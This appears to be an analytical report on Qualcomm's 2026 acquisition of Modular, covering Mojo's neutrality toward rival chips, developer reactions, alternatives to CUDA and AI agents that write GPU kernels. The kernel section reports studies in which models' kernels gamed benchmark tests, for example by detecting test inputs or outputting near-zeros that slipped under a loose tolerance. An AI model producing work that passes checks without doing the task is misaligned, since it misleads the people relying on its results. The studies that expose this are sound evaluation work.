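That is close to what Qualcomm has promised, but keeping Slurm neutral takes much less work. Slurm has to track how many accelerators a machine has and which are free, but it doesn't need a new matrix kernel for each one. Its licence, the GPL, is also stricter than Mojo's, because anyone who distributes a modified version has to provide the source code. Slurm gets a major release about every six months, so Nvidia has had few opportunities to favour its own chips, and it is too early to conclude that it has kept its promise. This may eventually become the most informative of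 the four cases, because Nvidia already has the large market share that Qualcomm hopes for.

Qualcomm itself made a similar promise to the users of Arduino, an Italian company whose cheap circuit boards and open designs are popular with students and hobbyists. When it agreed to buy Arduino in October 2025, Qualcomm said Arduino would keep its brand and continue to support chips from many makers. On the same day, Arduino announced the UNO Q, a board with a Qualcomm processor and a small control chip from STMicroelectronics.

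The first quarrel was over new conditions of use that Arduino published in November 2025. Adafruit, another maker of hobby electronics, criticised them for banning reverse engineering and for giving Arduino broad rights over what users uploaded. Arduino replied that the ban applied to its cloud services and that its open designs would stay open. The dispute showed how quickly an open-source community can become suspicious of a new owner. Qualcomm has so far done the opposite with Modular, loosening its licences within weeks of the purchase.

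Arduino is a useful precedent because Qualcomm bought it too and made nearly the same promise, but the comparison is weaker when it comes to other chipmakers. STMicroelectronics and the others supply Arduino with chips, which they can do without showing it unreleased designs. A hobby board also brings in far less money than an order from a cloud company, so Qualcomm has had little to gain from shutting them out.

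### Signs to watch

Techzine's *Mojo programming language reaches version 1.0* notes that developers and companies will have to trust Qualcomm not to steer the language in its own direction. They can check some of this themselves. The table lists what an outsider could observe or ask a chipmaker about, and how each item would look if the platform were neutral and if it were not.

| What to check | If Modular is neutral | If it gradually favours Qualcomm |
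|---|---|---|
| Time from a rival chip's launch to tuned support | About three months, as for AMD's MI355X | Longer with each generation, while Qualcomm's chips have support at launch |
| MAX's speed compared with the best other software on the same chip | Similar gaps on AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm chips | The gap grows on rivals' chips and shrinks on Qualcomm's |
| New features, such as a better way to store the key-value cache | They reach each chip in the order of customer demand | They reach Qualcomm's chips first, although few customers use them |
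| Published code | Kernels for Dragonfly appear alongside those for other chips | The fastest Dragonfly kernels stay private |
| Changes proposed by outside engineers | AMD's wait about as long for review as Qualcomm's | AMD's wait longer, or Modular rejects more of them without technical reasons |
| Decisions about the platform | Rivals' engineers can approve changes to the code for their own chips | Rivals can give advice, but only Qualcomm's employees decide |
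| Unreleased designs | Written limits on who may see them, which an outside auditor checks | A general promise of confidentiality |

The delay before new chips get support is the easiest sign to measure, because launch dates and release notes are public, but it is also easy to misread. Modular may be late with an AMD chip because AMD supplied few of them, refused to share details early or had faulty drivers. A late release in one year would mean little. It would be more worrying if support for both AMD's and Nvidia's chips took longer than it did before the purchase while Modular's engineers worked on a Qualcomm chip that customers couldn't yet buy.

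Speed is a better measure of effort, but somebody has to test it. In November 2025, before Qualcomm was involved, Hu and colleagues found that Mojo's attention kernel ran at half the best speed on AMD's MI355X. The most useful tests would repeat that comparison with every release. If the kernel still runs at 50% in 2027, Modular will have neglected AMD's customers, but not necessarily because of Qualcomm. If Mojo's kernels run at close to the best possible speed on Qualcomm's AI250 by then, favouritism becomes a more likely explanation.

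The first good opportunity to compare Modular's support for rival and Qualcomm chips will come in 2027. Its engineers will be preparing for two important chips, Nvidia's Rubin and Qualcomm's AI250, at about the same time. Rubin support would be due early that year if Modular works as quickly as it did on the MI355X, and Qualcomm plans to give customers AI250 samples around midyear. If Rubin support arrives only after the AI250 is ready, Modular should be able to explain why.

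## How developers and rival chipmakers responded

When Qualcomm announced the purchase in June 2026, some developers feared that the company would neglect Mojo or tailor it to Qualcomm chips. After Modular released the compiler's source code in August, developers argued instead about whether it had waited too long. Rival chipmakers have said much less. An AMD vice president appeared at Modular's conference and the chip startup d-Matrix endorsed its platform, but there is no public sign that any rival has contributed code since the purchase or ships Modular's software with its chips.

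The developers' comments come mainly from Modular's own forum and from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. At most a few dozen people wrote in any thread, and people with strong feelings are more likely to write. Their arguments are worth considering, but nobody can tell from these comments how common each opinion is.

### June: the fear of a "rug-pull"

Programmers call it a rug-pull when a company attracts users with promises of openness and then changes the terms once they depend on its software. In the forum thread *Qualcomm to Acquire Modular*, a user called monte wrote that many people had feared a rug-pull since Mojo's launch, and that selling the company before version 1.0 wouldn't reassure them. Monte expected most programmers to avoid building libraries for a language that its community doesn't control.

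Monte trusted Lattner and wasn't accusing Modular of anything, but worried that Qualcomm hadn't made Lattner's promises and had ambitious financial targets to meet. Monte also doubted that Qualcomm, with its large patent-licensing business, would stick to a permissive licence if the technology gave it an advantage over competitors, or that it would resist making Mojo run best on its own chips.

Modular has since resolved much of the doubt about Mojo's licensing, because nobody can withdraw the Apache licence from the compiler it published in August. More doubt remains about MAX, because its licence dated 21 October grants patent rights to MAX "as delivered to You by Modular", which may not cover a version that a rival has modified.

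Another user was surprised by the choice of buyer because Qualcomm had no reputation for supporting open source. Kausch, in *Open Source even after Qualcomm takeover?*, mentioned immature Linux support on Qualcomm's laptop chips and hoped that hobbyists and tiny startups would keep free access to Mojo and MAX. Kausch also thought it would be "weird" for Modular to keep stricter terms for chips other than Nvidia's once it supported Qualcomm's. Modular removed those device limits two months later and now charges no licence fees for MAX.

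Commenters on Hacker News disagreed about Qualcomm as a buyer. In a thread titled *Qualcomm to Acquire Modular*, one was mostly worried that Qualcomm wanted the AI software stack and would give the Mojo language low priority. Another called Qualcomm the worst possible buyer for Mojo. A defender pointed to Nuvia, a processor startup that Qualcomm bought in 2021 and whose designs it now uses in its laptop chips. Another commenter replied that the purchase had led to long delays and a legal fight with the chip designer Arm.

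Qualcomm's purchase of Nuvia is a mixed precedent. Qualcomm turned the team's work into successful products, but Nuvia had set out to make server processors and Qualcomm put its designs into laptops first. Nuvia's work also only had to serve Qualcomm's own chips, so it doesn't show how Qualcomm will treat software that rivals use.

Other commenters were more positive. One who had followed Modular for three years thought Qualcomm had acquired excellent engineers. Another argued that unless Modular planned to compete in hardware, it was always likely to end up with a smaller hardware company, since Nvidia wasn't going to buy it. This commenter thought an industry-wide consortium would have helped, and blamed Modular for expecting chipmakers to adopt its software without first building relationships with them. Modular's planned alliance programme looks like a late attempt to build those relationships.

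### The proposal for a foundation

Monte wanted Modular to hand Mojo to an independent non-profit foundation, as Rust's developers had done. The Rust Foundation, funded by several large technology companies, owns the language's trademarks and pays for shared infrastructure, while separate teams of developers decide how the language changes. A similar foundation could own the Mojo name, which Modular keeps under the present licence. It could also set rules for approving changes to the language, and no single chipmaker could alter those rules.

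A user called Yordan objected that a large owner can provide the money and relationships with important partners that developing a language requires. Yordan cited Python, Swift, React and PyTorch as successful projects with corporate backing. Monte answered that the Python Software Foundation owns Python, and that Meta's React and PyTorch have moved to independent foundations. Apple still owns Swift, and monte guessed that this was one reason fewer people use it, but admitted that the languages are hard to compare.

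These examples partly support both of them. React and PyTorch became popular while Meta still controlled them, so a language doesn't need a foundation from the start. But Qualcomm hopes to sell accelerators to Mojo's users, which Meta wasn't trying to do with PyTorch's. Swift is weak evidence either way, because most people learn it to write apps for Apple's devices and would have little use for it elsewhere, whoever owned it.

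Qualcomm could give the name and the final decisions to a foundation and still pay Modular's engineers, much as companies pay engineers to work on Linux and LLVM, so money is also a weaker objection than it seems. Lattner's small design team could keep designing the language too. But Qualcomm would lose the power to overrule everyone else, which it may not want to give up so soon after buying the company.

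Yordan later seemed to assume that Mojo would end up under something like Python's foundation anyway, and saw little reason for Qualcomm to press Modular for profits. Yordan considered the price small for a company worth more than $200 billion and called the purchase "almost philanthropic". That is hard to reconcile with what Qualcomm has told its investors, who expect Modular to help it sell chips. The one danger Yordan saw was that Qualcomm might push Modular to focus on inference for phones and other small devices.

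A foundation would only partly address monte's worry about hardware. It could stop Qualcomm from rejecting AMD's improvements without good reason, but it couldn't make Qualcomm's employees write kernels for AMD's GPUs. Rivals would have to pay their own engineers to write them or give the foundation enough money to hire some.

### What Modular answered

Lattner was optimistic in his public statement, saying the deal would speed up Modular's work and "mark a new era in open software development for Qualcomm" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Qualcomm Acquiring Modular*). On the forum, Modular's staff confirmed that they still planned to open Mojo's source in 2026 and would give details in August at ModCon, the company's developer conference. They said they couldn't answer the other questions yet and promised a community meeting about them.

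On the day Modular released the source code, Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, noted that the company had fulfilled a promise it made in May 2023.

There is no public record of the promised meeting. Topics in the company section of Modular's forum, which run to 11 November, include community meetings and conference talks but no meeting about the purchase. Modular may have held one elsewhere without announcing it there. The nearest equivalent is a live question session with Lattner and Davis about the new MAX licence, planned for 10 November, more than four months after the promise. Modular has apparently never responded publicly to the proposal for a foundation.

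The MAX licence makes that proposal more important. It allows companies to sell hosted services based on MAX if they display Modular's branding, which should reassure hosting companies. But anyone who distributes a modified version of MAX must distribute it as compiled code, and may publish the modified source only in a fork meant for contributing to a Modular project. The licence also forbids feeding MAX to an AI system to produce a substitute. Developers who lost confidence in Qualcomm could therefore set up a foundation for their own copy of Mojo, but they would need Modular's agreement to run the restricted parts of MAX as an independent open project.

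### August: a main objection removed, perhaps too late

The compiler's release drew more attention on Hacker News than the sale did. According to Plushcap, Modular's post about the release received 414 points, while its June post about the purchase received 67. A post about Mojo 1.0, a week before the compiler's release, received 432. A separate thread on Reuters' report of the deal received at least 158, so the score of Modular's own post understates interest in the sale. Points come from readers voting for posts they find interesting, and many of those readers may never have installed Mojo.

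Several commenters said they had stayed away from Mojo because its compiler was closed. In one Hacker News thread, a commenter called this a "knock-out criterion" for many people, and others wrote that they had been waiting for the source before trying the language. In another thread, a developer who had also waited had started using Mojo that week and was enjoying it. Modular hoped to win over developers like these, although trying a language is a much smaller step than using it at work.

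Opening the compiler changed little for developers who faced obstacles other than the licence. One had considered moving a Rust library for medical images to Mojo when version 1.0 came out, but decided that Mojo wasn't ready for that sort of work. Others wanted a Windows version, since some companies give their staff only Windows computers.

Some commenters thought Modular had already missed its chance. One doubted that Mojo would ever catch on, and another thought the long wait had used up much of the early enthusiasm. Enthusiasm may also have faded because people had been waiting for a faster Python, and the open compiler they got is for a different language. According to Willison, Modular originally wanted Mojo to run existing Python code, but in about August 2025 it stopped treating full compatibility as a firm goal.

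The delay matters much more to chipmakers that plan to write kernels in Mojo than to companies that rent Modular Cloud. Renters can ignore how popular the language is, but a chipmaker has to hire people who know it or train them, and its customers will want libraries and answers when something breaks. Meanwhile, Nvidia has made its own kernel tools easier to use.

The most pessimistic commenter thought that open-sourcing Mojo right after the purchase meant Qualcomm didn't care about the language and would let it die, break up Modular and make what money it could from the cloud service. Companies do sometimes publish software they no longer want to maintain, but as someone replied, Modular had planned the release long before Qualcomm appeared. Events since August don't fit the theory well either. Modular has released two more versions of Mojo, begun accepting changes to the compiler and published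 most of MAX's remaining source.

Another commenter asked whether Qualcomm was "commoditizing" its complements, a business strategy of lowering the price of what customers need alongside a company's main product in order to sell more of that product. A chipmaker may therefore gain by giving software away, which is a better explanation for the release than neglect.

Opinions of Qualcomm remained divided. One person urged others not to reward a notoriously closed company for a release it had been forced into. Another replied that chipmakers used to talk only to customers who would buy millions of parts, and that Qualcomm was now learning to attract ordinary developers and would probably make some mistakes.

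### What developers have done since

Developers' actions would be better evidence than their comments, but there is little to measure. Modular doesn't appear to have published download figures or the number of outside contributors to the compiler since August. No large project is known to have publicly adopted or dropped Mojo because of the purchase.

Volunteers are still working on Mojo libraries. Modular devoted its October community meeting to EmberJSON, a library for reading and writing JSON data. Its maintainer works for a company that processes heart images. Hacker News commenters recommended NuMojo, which aims to offer the features of Python's main numerical library and can also run on GPUs. Both libraries are useful, but they aren't evidence of whether companies are using Mojo in production.

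Modular also pays for some of this work through six-month community grants that start at $500, and in October it named the projects it was supporting. Grants that small can encourage volunteers but are too small to pay a developer's salary. For Mojo's libraries to grow quickly, other companies will have to pay people to write them.

Modular has become quieter, which is less encouraging. Plushcap lists about six posts a month for the first half of 2026 and about two a month since. *Modverse*, the company's roundup of community projects, appeared roughly monthly in the spring, but Plushcap lists no issue after 10 June, two weeks before the deal became public. Modular may have moved the roundup elsewhere, and a busy conference summer would explain part of the drop. Still, developers who were already nervous about the new owner now hear less from the company about what other users are doing.

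No senior employee is publicly known to have left Modular. That is good news for users, but it is weak evidence this early that senior staff will stay, because some executives would lose valuable shares if they left within four years. Losing the engineers who write the compiler and kernels would also matter, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

### What AMD's appearance amounted to

Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice president for AI software, appeared on stage at ModCon on 18 August. ServeTheHome, a server hardware publication, called this "a big deal" because AMD already earns substantial revenue from AI GPUs and could have treated Qualcomm purely as a competitor. NAND Research thought his appearance suggested that at least one major rival was willing to build on software Qualcomm owned.

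Neither account reports a specific commitment. Elangovan may have made one on stage, but AMD hasn't publicly promised engineers, early access to its chips or a plan to ship MAX with them. Its public support so far involves little commitment. Speaking at a conference takes a day and doesn't oblige a company to do anything more. An endorsement puts a company's reputation behind the software, contributing code takes its engineers' time, and shipping the software makes it answerable to customers when the software fails.

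The appearance also continued an older relationship, as AMD and Modular had announced a partnership in June 2025. AMD listed Lattner as a featured speaker at its developer day in 2026, when he still ran an independent Modular, and Elangovan spoke there too. Elangovan's presence in August is therefore good evidence that AMD didn't break off relations after the sale, but it doesn't show that AMD has become more committed.

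AMD has an obvious reason to stay friendly with Modular. Qualcomm pays Modular's engineers to tune software for AMD's GPUs, and customers who move their kernels from CUDA to Mojo can try AMD's chips more easily. NAND Research suggests that AMD may see Modular as a way to reach accelerators made by others, rather than as a replacement for ROCm, AMD's own counterpart to CUDA. The point about ROCm is convincing, since AMD would be foolish to let a competitor own its only GPU software, but it is less clear what AMD would gain from helping its customers reach other companies' chips.

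### d-Matrix and the other chipmakers

d-Matrix, a startup that makes inference chips, gave the clearest endorsement. In a statement that Modular published during the conference, d-Matrix's founder and chief executive, Sid Sheth, said the companies shared a commitment to mixing different kinds of hardware and called their partnership "a natural fit". Sheth didn't promise in the statement that MAX would run on d-Matrix's chips, and Modular didn't include them among the accelerators it supports.

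The relationship probably also began before the purchase. Modular's *ModCon is back!* named Sheth as a speaker on 17 June, a week before the deal became public. His endorsement in August is more informative than the invitation, because by then he knew who owned Modular. A startup would benefit more than AMD, since it would struggle to pay for its own compiler, modelling framework and server, but it would also lose more if it came to depend on a competitor.

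Modular's programme for the conference shows which other chipmakers were willing to take part:

| Company | Role at ModCon | Public endorsement since the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Vice president for AI software on stage | None beyond the appearance |
| d-Matrix | Engineer listed for a panel on using several kinds of chip | Yes, from its chief executive |
| AWS | Speaker listed for the same panel | None known |
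| Google | Google DeepMind speaker listed for a panel on building models | None known |
| Nvidia, Intel, Apple | No speaker listed | None known |

The panel with AWS also included Rashid Attar, a Qualcomm executive, so Amazon was at least willing to discuss the subject publicly with Qualcomm. Modular had just announced early support for Amazon's Trainium chips, but Amazon hasn't said whether it helped with that work or will recommend it to customers.

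The appearances by speakers from Google and GV, Alphabet's venture arm, do not show what Google's TPU team thinks of Modular. Google's speaker, Paige Bailey, leads developer relations for AI at Google DeepMind, and her panel was about models. Modular had announced her as a speaker in June, before the deal was public. The GV partner spoke about investing in AI, but GV had been one of Modular's shareholders. The TPU team has made no known statement about HTEC's work on TPUs.

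Logan Iyer, who oversees the Windows platform at Microsoft, endorsed the plan to bring Mojo to Windows. Microsoft also designs accelerators, but Iyer didn't mention them. He spoke about giving Windows developers more tools.

Nvidia, Intel and Apple have made no known public statement about the purchase. Nvidia was not on the programme, although Modular had presented a partnership with it at the 2023 conference and was still showing its software at Nvidia's own conference in March 2026. Nvidia may have distanced itself from Modular after the sale, or it may have had no reason to send anyone. Modular can keep supporting Nvidia's and Apple's GPUs without their public endorsement, as long as the drivers and documentation it needs remain available.

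## Other routes away from CUDA

Developers who don't want to depend on Qualcomm have other ways to leave CUDA, which differ mainly in how much of their software stays the same when the chip changes. AMD's HIP lets a team keep most of its CUDA-style source code, and translation layers such as ZLUDA and SCALE aim to preserve all of it. With a shared kernel language, the team rewrites its kernels once and compiles them for several chips. OpenXLA compiles a description of the whole model. With PyTorch or vLLM, most developers keep their Python code and rely on other people to write the kernels. Developers can now also have AI agents write new kernels for every chip, keeping only the tests.

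### AMD's counterpart to CUDA

AMD released ROCm, the software for programming its GPUs, in April 2016. Its language, HIP, is C++ with functions that mostly match CUDA's one for one. For example, `cudaMalloc`, which reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `hipMalloc`. AMD's hipBLAS and RCCL libraries likewise correspond to Nvidia's cuBLAS and NCCL. AMD regularly merges Nvidia's changes to NCCL into RCCL, according to AMD's *ROCm 10.0*, so AMD still follows an interface that Nvidia designs.

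The two languages are so similar that tools can do much of the conversion. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes one tool that replaces CUDA constructs while the program compiles and another that rewrites the source files beforehand. Most CUDA programs then run on AMD GPUs with little manual work, but they may not run fast, because the code may still be written for Nvidia's groups of 32 threads, for instance.

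Meta's experience is the best evidence of what this route can achieve. The company already used hundreds of thousands of AMD GPUs for inference. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, who work for Meta and AMD, describe how it then trained recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, using tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X GPUs. Across a representative set of models, the MI350X averaged 101% of the throughput of Nvidia's B200. This comparison somewhat favors AMD's chip, because Meta limits the B200 to 750 watts so that air can cool it, while the MI350X can use 1,000.

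It also took a lot of tuning. The team's methods made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port. Some of the gain came from changing the models to use the MI350X's larger memory, which a company serving somebody else's model can't do. Matrix multiplication remained a weak point, partly because hipBLAS handles irregular matrix shapes less well than cuBLAS.

### Running CUDA code on other chips

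ZLUDA runs CUDA programs on AMD GPUs without their source code. A CUDA program loads Nvidia's driver library when it starts, and ZLUDA supplies a substitute with the same file name. The substitute compiles the program's PTX into code for the AMD GPU and redirects calls to libraries such as cuBLAS to AMD's equivalents. But according to its *Quick start*, ZLUDA supports only AMD's recent consumer and integrated GPUs, not its server chips, so data centres can't use it.

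The project has also had trouble keeping sponsors. AMD paid for the work from about 2022, stopped in 2024 and then made the developer, Andrzej Janik, rebuild the code it had paid for. Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* reports that an undisclosed sponsor began funding the project later that year but has also stopped. Version 6 came out on 29 June 2026, according to Open Source For You's *ZLUDA v6 Update Brings Nvidia PhysX Boost To AMD Radeon GPUs*. Its main new feature is for old computer games, and ZLUDA is now Janik's weekend project.

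SCALE, from the London company Spectral Compute, replaces Nvidia's compiler and produces a program for an AMD GPU from the same CUDA source code. When the chip uses groups of 64 threads, SCALE can simulate groups of 32, so code that assumes Nvidia's group size still gives the right answer. Spectral Compute's *What's new?* (2026) lists support for the MI355X since November 2025. As of February, SCALE still lacked the matrix instructions for 8-bit and smaller floating-point numbers, which many current language models use.

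Spectral Compute advertises SCALE as 5.94 times as fast as HIP on AMD GPUs. That seems close to a best case, since TechSpot describes the gains as approaching six times "in some cases". SCALE is free for academic users but not for commercial users. In July 2026, PyTorch support was still only planned, so SCALE was more useful for scientific programs than for AI.

Another translator, chipStar, supports chips from more makers. It compiles CUDA and HIP kernels into SPIR-V, an intermediate form that no single chipmaker owns, and runs them through OpenCL, an older open standard for programming accelerators. Khronos Group (2026), the standards body behind both, lists AMD, Arm, Apple, Intel, Nvidia and RISC-V hardware as targets. Its examples are scientific programs that researchers moved from HIP to the Intel GPUs in the Aurora supercomputer. OpenCL probably isn't a good way to reach top speed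 in AI, because it doesn't expose many of the specialized features that the fastest AI kernels use.

### Shared kernel languages

Triton is Mojo's closest competitor for writing kernels. A programmer describes in Python what to do with one block of data, and the compiler divides the work among threads and manages the fast memory. Nvidia's CUDA Tile takes a similar approach for Nvidia's chips, while Triton also compiles for AMD's. Many developers use Triton without knowing it, because PyTorch's compiler generates Triton kernels.

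The drawback is that programmers can't control some of the details that most affect a kernel's speed. Hu and colleagues' AMD kernels, for example, were much faster than Triton's. Mojo gives programmers more control, but they have to write more of the chip-specific code themselves.

SYCL lets programmers write portable kernels in C++. Intel's SYCL compiler is part of oneAPI, a collection of compilers and libraries, and can also target Nvidia and AMD GPUs through Codeplay's plug-ins. Intel's SYCLomatic tool converts about 90% of a CUDA program to SYCL, according to TechSpot, and programmers convert the rest themselves.

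SYCL has the most independent governance of any kernel language here, but that hasn't made it popular in AI, where most developers write Python and look for existing kernels. Mojo could have the same problem even if a foundation governed it.

### Shared compilers, frameworks and servers

OpenXLA works at the level of the whole model. A framework such as JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch, passes a graph of operations to the XLA compiler, which combines operations and generates code for the chip. Developers don't have to write kernels, so it is a good way to move an ordinary model to a TPU. It handles unusual operations less well, because the compiler can combine and reorder the steps it receives but generally can't find a better algorithm. Google's engineers therefore still write some TPU kernels by hand in Pallas.

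PyTorch can use a different implementation of each operation for each type of chip. On AMD GPUs it keeps the device name "cuda", so many existing scripts run unchanged. vLLM, which serves models on top of PyTorch, shares the code that schedules requests and manages memory across chips, and uses separate attention kernels where chips need them. Both projects belong to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, so neither depends on a single chipmaker.

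A model can run in these frameworks long before it runs well. Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 397B model on 16 February 2026, and SemiAnalysis first tested it on the MI355X four days later with SGLang, another serving engine. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* shows that throughput per GPU on the same chip had risen by up to 19 times by 19 May. A customer who tested the chip in February might well have ruled it out.

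Testing lags too. A code change must pass vLLM's "gating" tests before it goes into the official version. AMD wanted the tests for its GPUs to reach at least 90% parity with those for CUDA by July 2026. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that this work went backwards when AMD's managers moved the necessary GPUs elsewhere. Without these tests, somebody improving vLLM for Nvidia's chips can break it on AMD's without noticing.

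| Route | What stays the same | State in 2026 | Chips | Who controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCm and HIP | Most CUDA-style source | Version 10.0; large-scale inference and training | AMD GPUs; HIP code also compiles for Nvidia's | AMD | Kernels need retuning after conversion |
| ZLUDA | The compiled CUDA program | Version 6; a hobby project | AMD consumer and integrated GPUs | Andrzej Janik | No server GPUs |
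| SCALE | CUDA source | On sale; PyTorch support planned in July | AMD and Nvidia GPUs | Spectral Compute | Gaps in support for AI software and small number formats |
| Triton | Kernel source | Widely used, often through PyTorch | Nvidia and AMD GPUs; some others through separate backends | OpenAI leads development | Little control over details that affect top speed |
| SYCL with oneAPI | Kernel source | Established in scientific computing | Intel CPUs and GPUs; Nvidia and AMD GPUs through plug-ins | Khronos (SYCL); Intel and the UXL Foundation (oneAPI) | Little AI software uses it |
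| OpenXLA | Description of the model | In production, above all on TPUs | TPUs, CPUs, Nvidia and AMD GPUs; others through plug-ins | Google leads, with other companies | Unusual operations still need handwritten kernels |
| PyTorch | The model's Python code | Standard framework; TPU backend in production, Trainium's in beta | Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple GPUs, CPUs, TPUs, Trainium | PyTorch Foundation | Speed and coverage vary between chips |
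| vLLM | The server and its interface | In production | Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs, TPUs; others through plug-ins | PyTorch Foundation | Tests for AMD's chips trail those for Nvidia's |
| Modular | Mojo source, model and server | In production on Nvidia and AMD GPUs; bring-up on TPUs and Trainium | Also CPUs, Apple GPUs and Qualcomm accelerators | Modular, under Qualcomm | The owner sells competing chips |

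Many companies combine several of these routes. A company running a model on an AMD GPU might use vLLM, which relies on PyTorch, which runs some kernels written in Triton and others from AMD's libraries. Modular is unusual because it offers its own version of nearly every layer, so customers have fewer projects to fit together but depend more on one company.

### How AI agents write kernels

An agent that writes kernels usually works in a loop. It starts with a reference, often a few lines of PyTorch that are correct but slow. It writes a kernel for the target chip and uses the compiler's error messages to fix it until it compiles. A test program then runs the kernel and the reference on the same inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. If they do, the program times the kernel over many runs and compares it with the existing software. The agent looks at the result,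 and often at a profile of where the time went, before trying again.

AMD has built such a loop into ROCm 10.0. Its Hyperloom system looks for the slowest parts of a whole inference workload, plans and makes changes, and checks the output. AMD says this cuts weeks of manual optimisation to hours. One component, GEAK, optimises kernels written in HIP, Triton and several other languages.

The loop only works if the tests are good, because the agent keeps whatever scores well. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that current tests often aren't. They gave seven models the problems in KernelBench, a public set of 250 PyTorch programs to speed up, and ran the generated code on Nvidia's H200. Each model had five separate attempts at every problem without feedback, so the study measures the first steps of the loop, not what an agent can reach after many rounds.

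By the standard measure, the best model, GPT-5.5, wrote kernels that averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues then let PyTorch use the GPU's matrix units for ordinary 32-bit multiplication, as most users would, and repeated the correctness test with inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. Its kernels were still faster on about half of the problems, and a developer can use only those.

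One of its kernels for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, appeared to be 374 times as fast. The standard test uses only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so the kernel passed by detecting the shape of the test data and returning the input. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed the error.

Other kernels pass the test while doing almost none of the required computation. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) describe a KernelBench problem that uses softmax, a function that turns a row of numbers into positive fractions adding up to one. The rows are so long that each correct fraction is about 0.0000025, while the test allows an error of 0.01, so a kernel that outputs only zeros passes. One kernel scored a 283-fold speedup while writing only 0.3% of its output. Another divided each row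 into 384 pieces and applied softmax to each, so the row added up to 384 instead of one. Agarwal and colleagues believed for two days that this kernel was their best result.

With better checks, they still found real progress. They had GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 single operations on Nvidia's A100, mainly in Triton, and compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. GPT-5.6 got 51 right and beat that baseline on 22, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. (The paper is inconsistent about whether it counted these 22 before or after its final checks.) The best open-weight model they tried got 17 right.

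These speedups matter less for a complete language model. If an operation takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times as fast, total running time falls by a fraction s × (1 − 1/σ). A 1.235-times speedup therefore saves 7.6% of the time if the operation takes up 40% of it, but only 0.6% if it takes up 3%. When Agarwal and colleagues profiled a 70-billion-parameter language model, 86% of its time went to matrix multiplication and attention kernels that they regarded as already optimal. They estimated that AI-written kernels for the rest would save about 1.3%. That estimate appears to use their better results from recommendation models. Using the results from the 56 general problems instead would give about 0.7%.

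This limit applies to Nvidia's own GPUs, where an agent would have to beat kernels that Nvidia's engineers have spent years on. An agent has much more room to improve the kernels for a newer chip. Porting is also less demanding, since a kernel for a chip that had none is valuable even if it isn't the fastest possible.

The strongest results of 2026 are in porting. In July, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described how Claude got the company's inference software running on AMD hardware over a weekend. The team had expected a big project, but one engineer started Claude on an AMD MI355X system and on Monday had a chart showing performance rising through the weekend (李, *一周末打通AMD全套适配*). In November, Anthropic told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to get prompt processing for one internal model to a usable speed on the MI355X, according to 新浪网's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡*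 (2026). *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that this used to take up to 12 months and that the model wrote almost all of the kernels by itself.

Prompt processing is only part of inference, and generating the answer may need different kernels. It is also unclear from "usable" how close the kernels came to the chip's best speed. But the result was evidently good enough to be part of a very large plan, under which AMD is to supply Anthropic with two gigawatts of newer GPUs, the first half due in early 2027 (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*).

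Meta uses agents in a similar way, to fix code that fails to compile after conversion to HIP and to write substitutes for rarely used CUDA libraries that ROCm lacks. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues also gave agents rules for tuning AMD kernels, and the agents made existing kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast. These agents had expert guidance, and faults in their work would eventually show up in the training system, so a company without these advantages may not get a fast kernel just by asking a model.

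### Whether cheap porting makes a common language unnecessary

If an agent can write a kernel for each chip in a few days, a common language saves little labour. The separate versions may also be faster, because the agent can use chip features that a shared language hides. A company would then need only a precise definition of what each kernel must calculate, and could have agents write the code whenever it bought a new chip. 李 argues more broadly that CUDA's protection was mostly the cost of engineers' time, which AI can now replace.

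In October 2025, Modular (2025) described tuning its stack for the MI355X in 14 days. Because the stack was portable, it already ran on the chip when the work began. Anthropic's agent took three days and didn't need a common language, though the comparison is rough because its job was different and probably narrower. A few years ago, a company without a portable stack would have been many months behind Modular.

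The usual reply is that somebody still has to verify, tune and maintain the generated code on every chip. Verification is the weakest part of this reply, because code in a common language also has to be tested on every chip. Modular's faulty attention kernel on AMD GPUs showed that shared source doesn't guarantee the same behavior across chips.

Maintenance is a better reason to share code. Suppose a company needs 40 kernels on each of four kinds of chip, and agents write all 160 separately. If each has a 1% chance of a fault that the tests miss, and the faults are independent, there is an 80% chance that at least one kernel is wrong. With 40 kernels, the chance would be 33%. A shared language wouldn't reduce the risk to 33%, because some faults occur on only one kind of chip, but engineers could correct a mistake in the shared code once for all four.

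New chips add to the work. Shan and colleagues point out that AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs different kernels, while Nvidia's Rubin is very similar to the generation before it. An agent can write the new kernels, but the company will have to keep testing both sets of kernels for as long as it uses both chips. A compiler for a common language would handle some of these differences, though the fastest kernels would probably still need new code.

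Agents also need hardware, because each one has to run its code on a real chip to test and time it. Shan and colleagues note that an engineer may have dozens of agents working at once. Even AMD doesn't have enough GPUs for its developers. A small company that wants to port to three chips would have to rent all three and keep some of each for later tests, so its main expense may shift from engineers to test machines.

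A simpler language may even help the agents. Agarwal and colleagues gave a small open model the same problems in CUDA and in Triton. It solved 10.7% in Triton but none in CUDA, where it mostly failed on the surrounding C++ code before reaching the kernel. GPT-5.6 and its successors make far fewer such mistakes, so Triton's advantage may disappear, but short kernels are still easier for people to review.

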